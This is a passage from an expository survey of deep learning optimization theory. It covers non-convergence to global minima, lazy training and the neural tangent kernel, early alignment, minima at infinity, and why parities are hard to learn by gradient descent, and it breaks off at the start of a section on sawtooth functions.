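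Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed despite their result, by reaching a loss that is strictly worse than the best possible but not far from it. The result does rule out the explanation that training works in this setting because it finds global minima.

The same caveat applies to an earlier version of the theorem. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) considered networks with one hidden layer and the expected loss over the whole population of inputs. They assumed that no ReLU network of the given kind computes the target exactly, which is true for any smooth curved target. They proved that the probability that training misses the lowest loss then tends to one as the width grows. Previous results had shown only that this probability is above zero. They also proved that the landscape contains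 a hierarchy of local minima at different heights, so a local minimum can be a good or bad outcome. In simplified cases, such as networks with one input where only the biases are trained, other researchers have proved that the loss at the local minima training reaches approaches the best loss as the network widens.

### Why very wide networks fit their training data

Du, Zhai and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent drives the training loss of a sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network to zero, and Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved a similar result for deep networks. Both proofs use the idea that each weight in a very wide network needs to move only a little.

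A model without any ReLU shows the effect exactly. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j v_j x,$$

and let the only training example be $f(1) = 1$. All weights start at 1 or $-1$. In half of the pairs $u_j$ and $v_j$ are equal and in the other half they are opposite, so the output starts at zero. Gradient flow multiplies the weights in the equal pairs by a common factor $e^{s}$ and those in the opposite pairs by $e^{-s}$, and the output becomes $\sqrt{m}\,\sinh(2s)$. Training therefore ends when $\sinh(2s) = 1/\sqrt{m}$. If the sum has the factor $1/m$ in front instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$, the condition becomes $\sinh(2s) = 1$, and the width drops out.

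| Pairs $m$ | Largest change in a weight, factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ | Largest change in a weight, factor $1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 55% |
| 100 | 5% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 55% |

With the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, many small changes in the same direction add up to a large change in the output. The weights of a wide network then stay close to their initial values $w_0$, and a first-order approximation is accurate throughout training:

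$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

In a ReLU network, this works because only a small share of the neurons switch on or off at any given example during training. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it can be a complicated function of $x$. Fitting it to data by least squares is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima.

Let $u$ be the list of outputs on the $n$ training examples, $y$ the list of labels, and the loss half the sum of squared errors. Under gradient flow the outputs follow

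$$\frac{du}{dt} = -K(u - y), \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla_w f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_j).$$

The matrix $K$ comes from the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry for two examples measures how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. In the wide limit $K$ hardly changes during training, and the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. If every eigenvalue is positive, the whole error decays to zero exponentially fast. The eigenvalues are all positive only if the $n$ gradients are linearly independent, which requires at least $n$ parameters. The proof's assumptions therefore already imply that the network can fit the data exactly.

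Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, compared how many parameters earlier theorems required to guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. For one hidden layer, two theorems required on the order of $n^2$ and $n^6$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Theorems for deep networks required $n^8$ or more, and one required more than $n^{60}$. With 50,000 training images, $n^8$ is about $4 \times 10^{37}$. Yet an 18-layer network with 11 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on every dataset they tried, including 50,000 images of random noise with random labels. The early theorems therefore showed that convergence is possible in principle, but they didn't explain why it happens in networks of ordinary size.

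Kawaguchi and Huang reduced the requirement to roughly $n$ times the number of outputs, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the depth and the input size. They also proved that no smaller number of parameters can work for all datasets. For 50,000 images and ten classes, this minimum is 500,000 parameters, well below 11 million. Their guarantee covers smooth activations, which can approximate ReLU but don't include it. They proved only that some architecture of that size works with some choice of step sizes, one for each parameter, so the result may not apply to the networks people train.

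In the near-linear regime, a network mostly learns how to combine the random features with which it started, as in the "representation guessing" of Drews and Kohler. Researchers call this lazy training. Suppose the target depends on only one of 1,000 inputs. A network that can move its weights freely can turn its neurons towards that input, whereas a network in the near-linear regime has to combine neurons that point in random directions. It may fit the training data exactly and still do badly on new examples. The convergence theorems are therefore poor evidence about networks whose success depends on learned features.

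The last column of the table corresponds to the mean-field regime, in which weights move substantially at any width. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that infinitely wide networks of this kind can also converge to a global minimum. They assume that neurons point in every direction, with both signs of output weight. If the fit can still improve, growing a neuron in some direction would lower the loss, and the assumption ensures that a neuron already points that way.

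### Between the two kinds of theorem

A network wide enough to fit its data still has inactive neurons, but it doesn't need them, because the active ones can reach zero loss and leave no error for a spike to correct. Jentzen and Riekert make the same distinction. The positive results hold where the network can match all the data exactly, and their own assumptions exclude that case.

So "as the network grows" means different things in the two kinds of theorem. A hidden layer of $M - 1$ ReLU neurons and an output bias can fit any $M$ distinct inputs by joining the labels with straight line segments along one direction. If the dataset stays fixed while the network widens, the lowest possible loss eventually falls to zero and the theorem of Do and colleagues no longer applies. For a single hidden layer, the theorem requires datasets that keep outgrowing the network.

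When a network has barely enough neurons to fit the data exactly, inactive neurons can still prevent it from doing so. Suppose 101 points lie on a line between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 100 hidden neurons can fit them exactly, but the fit needs at least 99 kinks and each neuron supplies only one, so two inactive neurons prevent an exact fit. If each neuron's weight and bias are drawn from the same normal distribution, a neuron starts inactive with probability $3/8$, so the layer needs about 160 neurons to start with 100 active ones. Even then, training has to move the kinks to the right places. The negative theorem doesn't cover this example because the lowest loss is zero, and 100 neurons are far too few for the early convergence theorems.

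### Three points that no width can fit

One might still hope that a network far above this boundary always reaches zero loss. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, found a dataset of three points on which it doesn't. A case that meets their conditions has inputs $-0.9$, $0$ and $0.9$ with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, and no output bias. Two neurons can fit the data exactly:

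$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 1.056x + 0.05) + \max(0,\ -1.056x + 0.05).$$

Gradient flow from a small initialisation never reaches this function or any other exact fit, however many neurons the network has. It ends with an output of 0.7 at all three points, matching their least-squares line, and a mean squared error of 0.18.

The failure begins while the weights are still small. The network's output is then almost zero, so the errors are essentially the labels, and they are the same for every neuron. With a constant 1 appended for the bias, the inputs are $(-0.9, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.9, 1)$. A neuron with positive output weight turns towards the sum of the points on which it is active, weighted by their labels. If it is active only on the right-hand point, it turns towards $(0.9, 1)$. Weights of $(0.9, 1)$ would give $-0.81 + 1 = 0.19$ on the left-hand point, which is positive, so the neuron becomes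 active there too as it turns. Once it is active on all three points, the weighted sum is $(0, 2.1)$, and the neuron turns towards a flat function. Every neuron with positive output weight ends up pointing this way, except those that start inactive on all three points and never move.

Boursier and Flammarion call this phase early alignment, which Maennel and colleagues first described in 2018. It happens before the weights grow because directions turn in a time that hardly depends on the size of the weights. The weights grow roughly exponentially, so they need a time proportional to $\ln(1/\lambda)$ to get from a small size $\lambda$ to size one. A smaller initialisation therefore leaves more time for alignment.

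When the aligned neurons grow, they act as a single neuron and settle on the best line, which is 0.3 too low at both ends and 0.6 too high in the middle. A positive neuron active at only one end could reduce these errors, but none is left. A negative neuron could pull the middle down, but it would pull the two ends down by at least twice as much in total. Since the error at each end is half as large as in the middle, the improvement in the middle would at best offset the harm at the ends. The negative neurons can't change sign, because Boursier and Flammarion assume that each neuron starts with an output weight at least as large as its input weights, which makes the conserved quantity of the previous section zero or negative.

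How small the initialisation must be depends on the three points but not on the width, so the result also holds for an infinitely wide network. This is surprising given the theorem of Chizat and Bach, but consistent with it, because that theorem assumes a differentiable activation. A related theorem for ReLU networks assumes infinitely many data points. Under either assumption, neurons continue to cover all directions throughout training, and much of the argument depends on this coverage. With ReLU and three points, early alignment destroys it.

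Several changes prevent the failure in this example. If the input weights start larger than the output weights, some negative neurons change sign during early alignment, the neurons still cover all directions, and training reaches zero loss. A leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative sums, also helps if the network is wide enough. A sufficiently large initialisation leads to the lazy regime, where training converges reliably but features don't develop. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise in practice, though little theory covers that case.

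The example still holds when the points move slightly, and in experiments gradient descent failed in the same way on similar points outside the proven range. On a larger dataset, the network ended up equivalent to five neurons where an exact fit needed eight, even though it started with larger input weights, so larger input weights aren't a general remedy. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that such failures are common when the examples outnumber the input dimensions, but they have a proof only for the three-point case.

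Failing to fit the data isn't always bad. If the middle label is low because of noise and the truth is a flat line, 0.7 is a better answer than a function that bends through every point. Early alignment pushes the network towards functions that a few neurons can express, and this is the benefit implied by the two-edged sword in the paper's title. In later work on data from a linear model, Boursier and Flammarion confirmed that networks that stop at such points can predict new examples well.

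### When the best fit lies at infinity

All of this assumes that there is a lowest loss to attain. With smooth activations there may be none, even when the loss can get as close to zero as desired. Take the softplus activation, $\sigma(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, which is a rounded ReLU, and the target $x^2$. Two hidden neurons and an output bias give

$$f_h(x) = \frac{4}{h^2}\Big[\sigma(hx) + \sigma(-hx) - 2\ln 2\Big] \approx x^2 - \frac{h^2 x^4}{24}.$$

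For inputs between $-1$ and 1, $h = 0.1$ gives an error of at most about 0.0004, with output weights of 400. At $h = 0.01$, the error falls to about 0.000004 and the output weights rise to 40,000. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 requires weights 100 times larger, and no finite weights make it zero.

In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved that no choice of weights avoids this. Their theorem covers polynomial targets of degree two or more and several common smooth activations, including the logistic function, tanh, softplus and GELU. A network with such an activation grows at most linearly far from the origin, so it can't equal such a polynomial everywhere. The activations are also regular enough that, for a given architecture, a network that matched the polynomial at enough generic sample points would have to match it everywhere. The loss on a large enough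 dataset is therefore positive for every choice of weights.

Yet a fixed network of moderate size can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. For one output, $m$ inputs and degree $n$, a hidden layer of $\binom{n+m}{m} - m$ neurons is enough if the other layers aren't too narrow. This gives 2 neurons for $x^2$, as in the example, and 56 for a quadratic function of ten inputs. The universal approximation theorem is weaker here because it lets the network grow as the tolerance shrinks.

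Kranz and colleagues studied what training does with these activations when there is no minimum to find. They showed that gradient flow either converges to a point where the gradient is zero or sends the weights to infinity while the loss approaches a limit. For polynomial targets, they also showed that there is a threshold $\varepsilon$ such that once the loss falls below $\varepsilon$, it tends to zero and the weights grow without bound. The theorem doesn't give the size of $\varepsilon$ or the probability that a run from an ordinary initialisation gets below it, so it leaves open how often this happens.

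The experiments suggest that good starts aren't rare. Kranz and colleagues trained small networks with three hidden layers on polynomials with one, two and four inputs, using five activations and twenty random initialisations for each. The size of the weights grew as the loss fell, both in these networks and in others that classified handwritten digits or approximated solutions of differential equations. However, growth over a finite run can't prove that the weights diverge, and the proof covers gradient flow rather than SGD or Adam.

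The result also doesn't apply to ReLU networks on polynomial targets, for which minima exist. It doesn't apply with an L2 penalty either, because the penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss and so guarantees a minimum at finite weights. In the cases it does cover, no run ever reaches a global minimum, but a run can still meet any tolerance set in advance if it has enough steps.

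## Parity: a function that is easy to build and hard to learn by gradient

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. In the learning problem, the target function is the parity of a hidden subset of the $n$ input bits. The learner sees random inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

Trapped and inactive neurons become less of a problem in wide networks with a suitable initialization. Parity, by contrast, is hard because the gradient hardly depends on which subset of the input bits is the right one, however wide the network is.

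### A small network and a fast algorithm

If three bits count and $s$ is their sum, their parity is

$$[s \geq 1] - [s \geq 2] + [s \geq 3],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As $s$ goes from 0 to 3, the output goes 0, 1, 0, 1. Each bracket is a threshold unit with input weight 1 from the three relevant bits and 0 from all the others. For $k$ relevant bits, $k$ such units with alternating signs are enough. ReLU units work too. For three bits, $\max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2)$ gives the same four outputs.

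The hidden subset is also easy to find from data. Let $a_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is in the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation in the $a_i$ modulo 2. With three bits, the examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give

$$a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad a_2 + a_3 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0.$$

The first and third equations give $a_3 = 1$, so $a_2 = 0$ and $a_1 = 1$, and the subset is bits 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination does this for any $n$. Abbe and Sandon (2018) point out in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that it needs only slightly more than $n$ noiseless examples. With $n + m$ random examples, the chance that more than one subset fits is below $2^{-m}$, so for 30 bits, 40 examples are enough more than 99.9% of the time.

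Abbe and Sandon also tried a neural network on a visual version of the task. Each image was a 13-by-13 grid of squares, each black with probability one half, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units learned 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on test images. Gaussian elimination could have identified any hidden subset of the 169 squares from fewer than 200 examples.

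### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

The algebra is simpler if we write bit 0 as $1$ and bit 1 as $-1$. The parity of a subset $S$ is then the product of its bits, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. If $S$ and $S'$ differ, $\chi_S \chi_{S'}$ is the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of them, and its average over all inputs is zero. Two different parities therefore agree on exactly half the inputs. A guess at $S$ that gets nine of ten relevant bits right predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so we can't tell from the error rate that the guess is close.

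Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output and let the loss be half the expected squared error. Write $g_j(x)$ for the derivative of $p_w(x)$ with respect to weight $w_j$. The slope of the loss along $w_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \mathbb{E}[p_w(x)\, g_j(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\, g_j(x)].$$

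The first term is the same for every target. The second is the correlation between $g_j$ and the target. Since the $2^n$ parities form an orthonormal basis for functions of $n$ bits, the squares of these correlations add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\, g_j(x)]^2 = \mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2].$$

The average over all $2^n$ targets is therefore $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/2^n$. If $G^2$ is the sum of $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$ over the weights, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a mean square of $G^2/2^n$. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives this as an upper bound and extends it to common classification losses.

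For $n = 30$, $2^n$ is about 1.07 billion, so the mean square is about $9 \times 10^{-10}\, G^2$ and the typical length, its square root, is about $3 \times 10^{-5}\, G$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent a difference this small, but sampling error hides it. Averaging over $B$ random examples leaves an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{B}$ times the size of a single example's contribution. To bring the error down to the size of the signal, a batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are inputs. For $n = 100$, the typical length is about $9 \times 10^{-16}\, G$, and 32-bit rounding would hide it too.

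This holds at any fixed point in parameter space and for any architecture. A given setting of the weights may correlate with a few parities, but it can't correlate much with many of them. The first step is therefore almost the same for nearly all targets, as is the next, so the run follows roughly the path it would have taken on random labels.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units, more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $n$ grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. They note that poor local minima and saddle points don't seem to be the cause of the failure.

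### Statistical queries and the fine print

Michael Kearns introduced a general model of this kind of learning in 1993. A statistical query learner chooses a function $\phi(x, y)$ of an input and its label, with values between $-1$ and 1, and receives the expected value of $\phi$ to within some tolerance $\tau$. It can compute an approximate gradient with one query per weight, after rescaling. The learner never sees individual examples, so Gaussian elimination, which needs the exact equation from each example, doesn't fit the model.

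The sum of squares above also limits how many parities a query can rule out. Any $\phi(x, y)$ can be written as $a(x) + y\,b(x)$, with $b$ between $-1$ and 1, and only the second term depends on the target. At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can correlate with $b$ by more than $\tau$. For all the others, the average of $a$ is an acceptable answer, so the query need not distinguish between them. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities. There are about $10^{30}$ parities on 100 bits, so the learner needs around $10^{24}$ queries. For 30 bits, the same argument requires only about 1,100 queries, fewer than a small network makes in one step. The evidence for failure at 30 bits is therefore experimental, and the theory shows how quickly the problem grows with the number of bits.

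*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a version for gradient descent itself. It covers every network of polynomial size (no larger than some fixed power of $n$) and every starting point, and it assumes that each step uses the exact average gradient plus a little random noise. For large $n$, the accuracy on a random parity stays below $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$ if training takes fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, the step size and the cap on the derivatives are at most $2^{n/10}$, and the noise has variance at least $2^{-n/10}$.

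The noise can be tiny, with a variance of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for 1,000 bits. Rounding would remove noise of that size from the labels, and Gaussian elimination would still succeed, so the failure comes from the method rather than from corrupted data. The theorem does need some noise, because in exact arithmetic a designer could start parts of the network at local maxima, where even the slightest dependence on the target would grow over time. The impossibility result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite also assumes an error in each gradient, though that error can be much smaller than machine precision.

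Batch size is a more serious restriction. For gradients that average over $m$ fresh examples, Abbe and Sandon proved that

$$\text{accuracy} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + 2^{-n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $J$ adds up the step size times the gradient's length over a run on random labels. If $J/\sigma$ is 100, the bound drops to 51% only when $m$ reaches about $10^{16}$. For the batches of a few hundred examples that people actually use, it usually rules out nothing.

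*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (September 2026) finds the same gap. It observes that ReLU networks whose width is proportional to $n$ can compute every parity, but concludes that gradient descent can't learn, in a polynomial number of steps, every function that such networks compute. This conclusion concerns the worst target, so most targets may still be easy to learn, and the paper's definition of gradient descent excludes SGD.

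### A start that contains a learning algorithm

The gap for small batches is real, because Abbe and Sandon also proved that SGD can learn parities when it processes one example at a time. More generally, they showed that if some algorithm learns a family of targets in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then there is a polynomial-size network, with a specially constructed initialization, that SGD trains to nearly the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps.

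The initial weights don't depend on the hidden subset. Some parts of the network act as memory and others compute, and their initial weights make each SGD update perform part of the chosen algorithm. For parity, that algorithm can be a form of Gaussian elimination. The construction tolerates a small amount of noise that is enough to defeat gradient descent on the full average. Single examples matter because each one provides a whole equation, while averaging over all inputs mixes the equations together.

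Unlike the hat with hand-set weights, this network doesn't start with the answer. Training finds the unknown subset, but it uses a method built into the initial weights. An ordinary random initialisation would almost never produce such a network, so the theorem gives little reason to expect training to succeed from a typical start. It does mean that "SGD can't learn parity" is false unless the claim specifies the initialisation.

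### The symmetry of a random start

In a random start, the first-layer weights usually have the same distribution for every input. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3 out of 30. Swapping bits 3 and 17 throughout the data makes the relevant bits 1, 2 and 17. If we also swap the corresponding first-layer weights, every training step is the same as before, apart from the swap. When those weights are independent draws from one distribution, the swapped start is as likely as the original, so training has the same chance of success on both targets. By the same reasoning, it has the same chance on all 4,060 subsets of three bits.

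Learning one fixed parity from such a start is therefore as hard as learning an unknown parity of the same size. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, generalised this argument to other symmetries and gave a sharper bound. For noisy gradient descent on a parity of $k$ out of $n$ bits, the probability of beating the trivial loss by $\varepsilon$ within $T$ steps is at most

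$$\frac{\eta R}{2\tau}\sqrt{TC} + \frac{C}{\varepsilon}, \qquad C = \binom{n}{k}^{-1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $R$ caps the size of the network's gradients, $\tau$ is now the standard deviation of the noise, and the trivial loss is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. With 50 relevant bits out of 100, $C$ is about $10^{-29}$. Even if $\eta R/2\tau$ is a million, the probability of success after a million steps is at most about 3 in a million, unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny. With three relevant bits out of 100, $C$ is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$, and the bound on this probability is far above 1, so it rules nothing out.

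Abbe and Boix-Adserà also extended the argument to SGD on single examples. For this they assumed, as cryptographers believe, that no fast algorithm can recover a hidden parity when some of the labels are wrong. Under this assumption, SGD from an independent, symmetric random start can't efficiently learn the sum of $n$ inputs of $\pm 1$ modulo 8 from noisy labels, even though this target is fixed and simple to write down. The start is equally likely to have any pattern of signs, so a network that learned this sum could also learn it with unknown signs on the inputs, which is as hard as the cryptographic problem.

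The swapping argument does not apply to the parity of all $n$ bits, because only one subset has that size. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, found that whether a network learns this parity depends on the distribution of its initial weights. If each first-layer weight starts at $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a network with one hidden ReLU layer learns the full parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps. When the weights start from a Gaussian distribution instead, noisy gradient descent with the same kind of loss does no better than guessing in polynomial time.

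A four-bit example shows why starting with weights of $1$ and $-1$ works. Take a neuron with input weights $(1, 1, -1, 1)$. When the input equals the weights, the weighted sum is 4 and the product of the bits is $-1$. Each bit that differs from its weight lowers the sum by 2 and reverses the sign of the product. So the product is $-1$ at sums of 4, 0 and $-4$, and 1 at sums of 2 and $-2$. The sum determines the parity, and training only has to combine many neurons with suitable output weights. In one version of the theorem, a single step on the output weights is enough, given on the order of $n^4$ hidden neurons. With Gaussian weights, inputs with opposite parities can give almost the same sum.

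The advantage of starting from $\pm 1$ weights is fragile. Abbe and colleagues proved that the full parity remains learnable when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of order $1/n$ is added to these weights, and they argue that noise with a large enough constant standard deviation prevents learning. It is not known whether the parity is learnable at noise levels in between. This is a clear example of the start alone determining whether training can reach a function, although few practical targets match $\pm 1$ weights so closely.

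### Sparse parities and hidden progress

When only a few bits count, ordinary training often works. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 configurations of small networks on parities of $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of $n$ = 10, 20 or 30. Each batch contained 1 to 1,024 fresh random examples. For every combination of network, batch size, loss and initialisation, at least one step size led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, close to the limit for statistical queries. Some of the successful networks had only ten hidden units, so success didn't require great width.

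The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that this was not a random search eventually getting lucky. A random search over subsets is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs from the same initial weights took similar times even with different batches, so the initial weights largely determined how long training took. Wider networks also brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of candidates.

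A single ReLU neuron with all input weights equal to 1 shows where the signal comes from. Barak and colleagues use the correlation loss, $-y\,p_w(x)$, for this calculation. The slope along a relevant weight is then the correlation between the neuron's on-off state and the parity of the other $k - 1$ relevant bits. For an irrelevant weight, it is the correlation with a parity of $k + 1$ bits. The neuron is on when most bits are 1, and majority functions correlate less with parities of more bits (up to about half of $n$). For $n = 31$ the slopes have these sizes:

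| Relevant bits | Slope, relevant weight | Slope, irrelevant weight | Batch at which sampling error equals the relevant slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | about 80,000 |

The gradient therefore favours the relevant bits from the start, though the signal weakens quickly as $k$ grows. Smaller batches can still work because the signal accumulates over many steps while the sampling errors partly cancel. Barak and colleagues proved convergence for a one-hidden-layer network with a special $\pm 1$ initialisation, but only for batches on the order of $n^k$ examples. Training also succeeded in their experiments with small batches and Gaussian initialisation, but they could not prove convergence in those cases.

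An idealised network shows why the error drops so suddenly. Its input is split into three blocks of 101 bits, with one relevant bit in each, and the network multiplies three weighted sums, one per block. All weights start at 1. Under gradient flow with the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights don't move, and each relevant weight $v$ follows $dv/dt = v^2$, because its slope is the product of the other two relevant weights, which also equal $v$. The solution is $v = 1/(1 - t)$.

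| Time $t$ | Relevant weight $v$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | just under 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | still above 49% until this point |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 7% |
| 0.967 | 30 | below 1% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, but the 100 irrelevant weights in each block mask their effect until $v$ approaches 10. Barak and colleagues proved that as the blocks get longer, the share of training time spent above 49% error tends to one. They found similar hidden progress in ordinary networks by tracking how far the weights had moved from their initial values.

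This kind of learning requires the weights to move. In the near-linear regime of very wide networks, where training only recombines the initial features, the network needs roughly as many features as there are possible subsets, unless its output weights are very large. For this reason, *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (October 2026) mentions parities as a standard way to separate feature learning from methods with fixed features. It also describes them as prototypical hard targets.

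### Staircases and curricula

Other targets contain a three-bit parity but give the learner an easier route to it. With uniformly random bits, consider

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3.$$

The first bit by itself correlates with $f$, so gradient descent can pick it out from the rest. Once some neurons depend on $x_1$, the term $x_1 x_2$ gives the loss a clear slope in those neurons' weights on $x_2$, and training then picks up $x_3$ in the same way. Researchers call $f$ a staircase function. The parity $x_1 x_2 x_3$ alone has no lower-order terms, so training has to find all three bits together.

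The leap of a function is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. In Abbe and Boix-Adserà's examples, the staircase above has leap 1, $x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3$ has leap 2, and $x_1 x_2 x_3 + x_4$ has leap 3, because $x_1 x_2 x_3$ adds three new variables whether it comes before or after $x_4$. They proved that noisy gradient descent from a symmetric start needs at least on the order of $n^L$ steps to learn a target of leap $L$ on a fixed number of bits, if the step size, noise and gradient cap stay fixed.

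Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that SGD has a running time of about $n^{\max(L, 2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer, under extra assumptions on how SGD runs. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the conjectured running time is $10^6$ for the three-bit parity and $10^4$ for the staircase, even though the staircase has the longer formula.

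Labels for intermediate steps can help in a similar way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. A network that was also trained on labels for the individual lines did better after 2,500 steps than one trained on the parity alone did after 20,000. The gap widened with the number of images, until training on the parity alone made no progress. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) makes a related argument about chains of three-bit parities. Revealing one of the three bits leaves a two-bit parity, which lowers the expected number of examples from around $n^2$ to around $n$.

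A curriculum can also keep the target and change the inputs. Suppose each bit is independent and has mean $\mu$ rather than zero, so it equals 1 more often than $-1$. For a parity of $k$ bits, the covariance between the label and bit $i$ is

$$\mu^{k-1}(1 - \mu^2) \ \text{ if } i \text{ is relevant}, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if it is not}.$$

With uniform inputs, $\mu = 0$ and every bit is independent of a parity of two or more bits. If the parity depends on 50 of 100 bits and $\mu = 0.98$, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is about 0.015. Because the bits and the label also vary less than with uniform inputs, a few thousand examples are enough to tell the relevant bits from the others. Training can start with these biased inputs and switch to uniform ones once the network has found the relevant bits.

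Cornacchia and Mossel proved in 2023 that a curriculum of this kind can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn parities. Abbe and colleagues also cite parities as a case where a curriculum has an advantage over standard training. But someone must be able to choose the inputs, because strongly biased inputs are extremely rare in a fixed set of uniformly random examples when $n$ is large.

### Program search against gradient training

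A short program can compute any parity, so one alternative is to search over programs instead of weights. In *LLM-ERM*, Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this without changing any weights. They gave 100 labelled examples to GPT-5 and asked for a short Python function that fits them. They repeated this up to five times in most cases, tested each function on 100 further examples, and kept the one with the fewest errors.

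For comparison, they trained a transformer from random weights on 200 examples for 200 passes. It had about 1.4 billion parameters and followed the Qwen3-1.7B design. It classified every training example correctly. Accuracy on 10,000 new examples was as follows:

| Target | Transformer, 20 inputs | Transformer, 100 inputs | Program search, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 50.5% | 49.3% | exact program |
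| Parity of 3 random bits | 49.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 random bits | 49.4% | 50.3% | 100% |
| Contains the pattern 00111111 | 97.5% | 53.6% | exact program |
| Parity based on the SHA-256 hash | 48.3% | 49.8% | 50.1% |

The transformer did well on short inputs when it could look for a local pattern, but it never learned a parity. Program search failed on SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with a short program but outputs designed to look random. Singhal and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer, with about 76 million parameters, on 100,000 examples for 1,000 passes, and it still performed at chance on the ten-bit parity.

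Some of these results reflect the amount of data more than gradient descent. Small networks in the experiments of Barak and colleagues learned three-bit parities from a steady supply of fresh examples, so the failure on 200 examples doesn't show that gradient descent can't learn that target. The failure on ten-bit parity is stronger evidence of a difficulty with gradient descent, but it was expected. Even with only 20 inputs, training that needs $n^{k-1}$ steps would take around $5 \times 10^{11}$, and the smaller transformer took about 400,000.

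In these experiments, the paper uses the name SGD for AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, but its lower bound covers SGD that changes one weight at a time using fresh examples. The paper also lists the parity of all bits as exponentially hard for statistical queries. That is true of the class of all parities, but as Abbe and colleagues point out, a class with a single known member requires no queries. The difficulty of learning the full parity by gradient descent depends on the initialization.

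GPT-5 is itself a product of gradient-based training on an enormous amount of text, so this is not a comparison between gradient descent and something independent of it. In its published reasoning on a ten-bit parity, GPT-5 began with simple rules of thumb and then turned to linear algebra modulo 2, which is how Gaussian elimination finds the subset. Like Abbe and Sandon's specially constructed starting point, it had a suitable learning algorithm available before the first example arrived.

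Pretraining alone didn't give the smaller models this ability. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of around a billion parameters on the same 200 examples, and the models' accuracy on parities stayed near 50%. Models of around 30 billion parameters that saw all the examples in the prompt and had to predict a label directly did no better. GPT-5 had more capacity, but it also had the different task of reasoning at length and writing a program that the experimenters could check.

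## Sawtooth functions and other finely tuned solutions

Parity is hard partly because the gradient is nearly the same for so many candidate subsets. Gradient descent can also fail on a single, known function of one variable. The standard example is a sawtooth that Matus Telgarsky constructed in 2015. A deep network can compute it with very few neurons, but only if their weights match one another closely.

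### Folding the line

The building block is the tent map,

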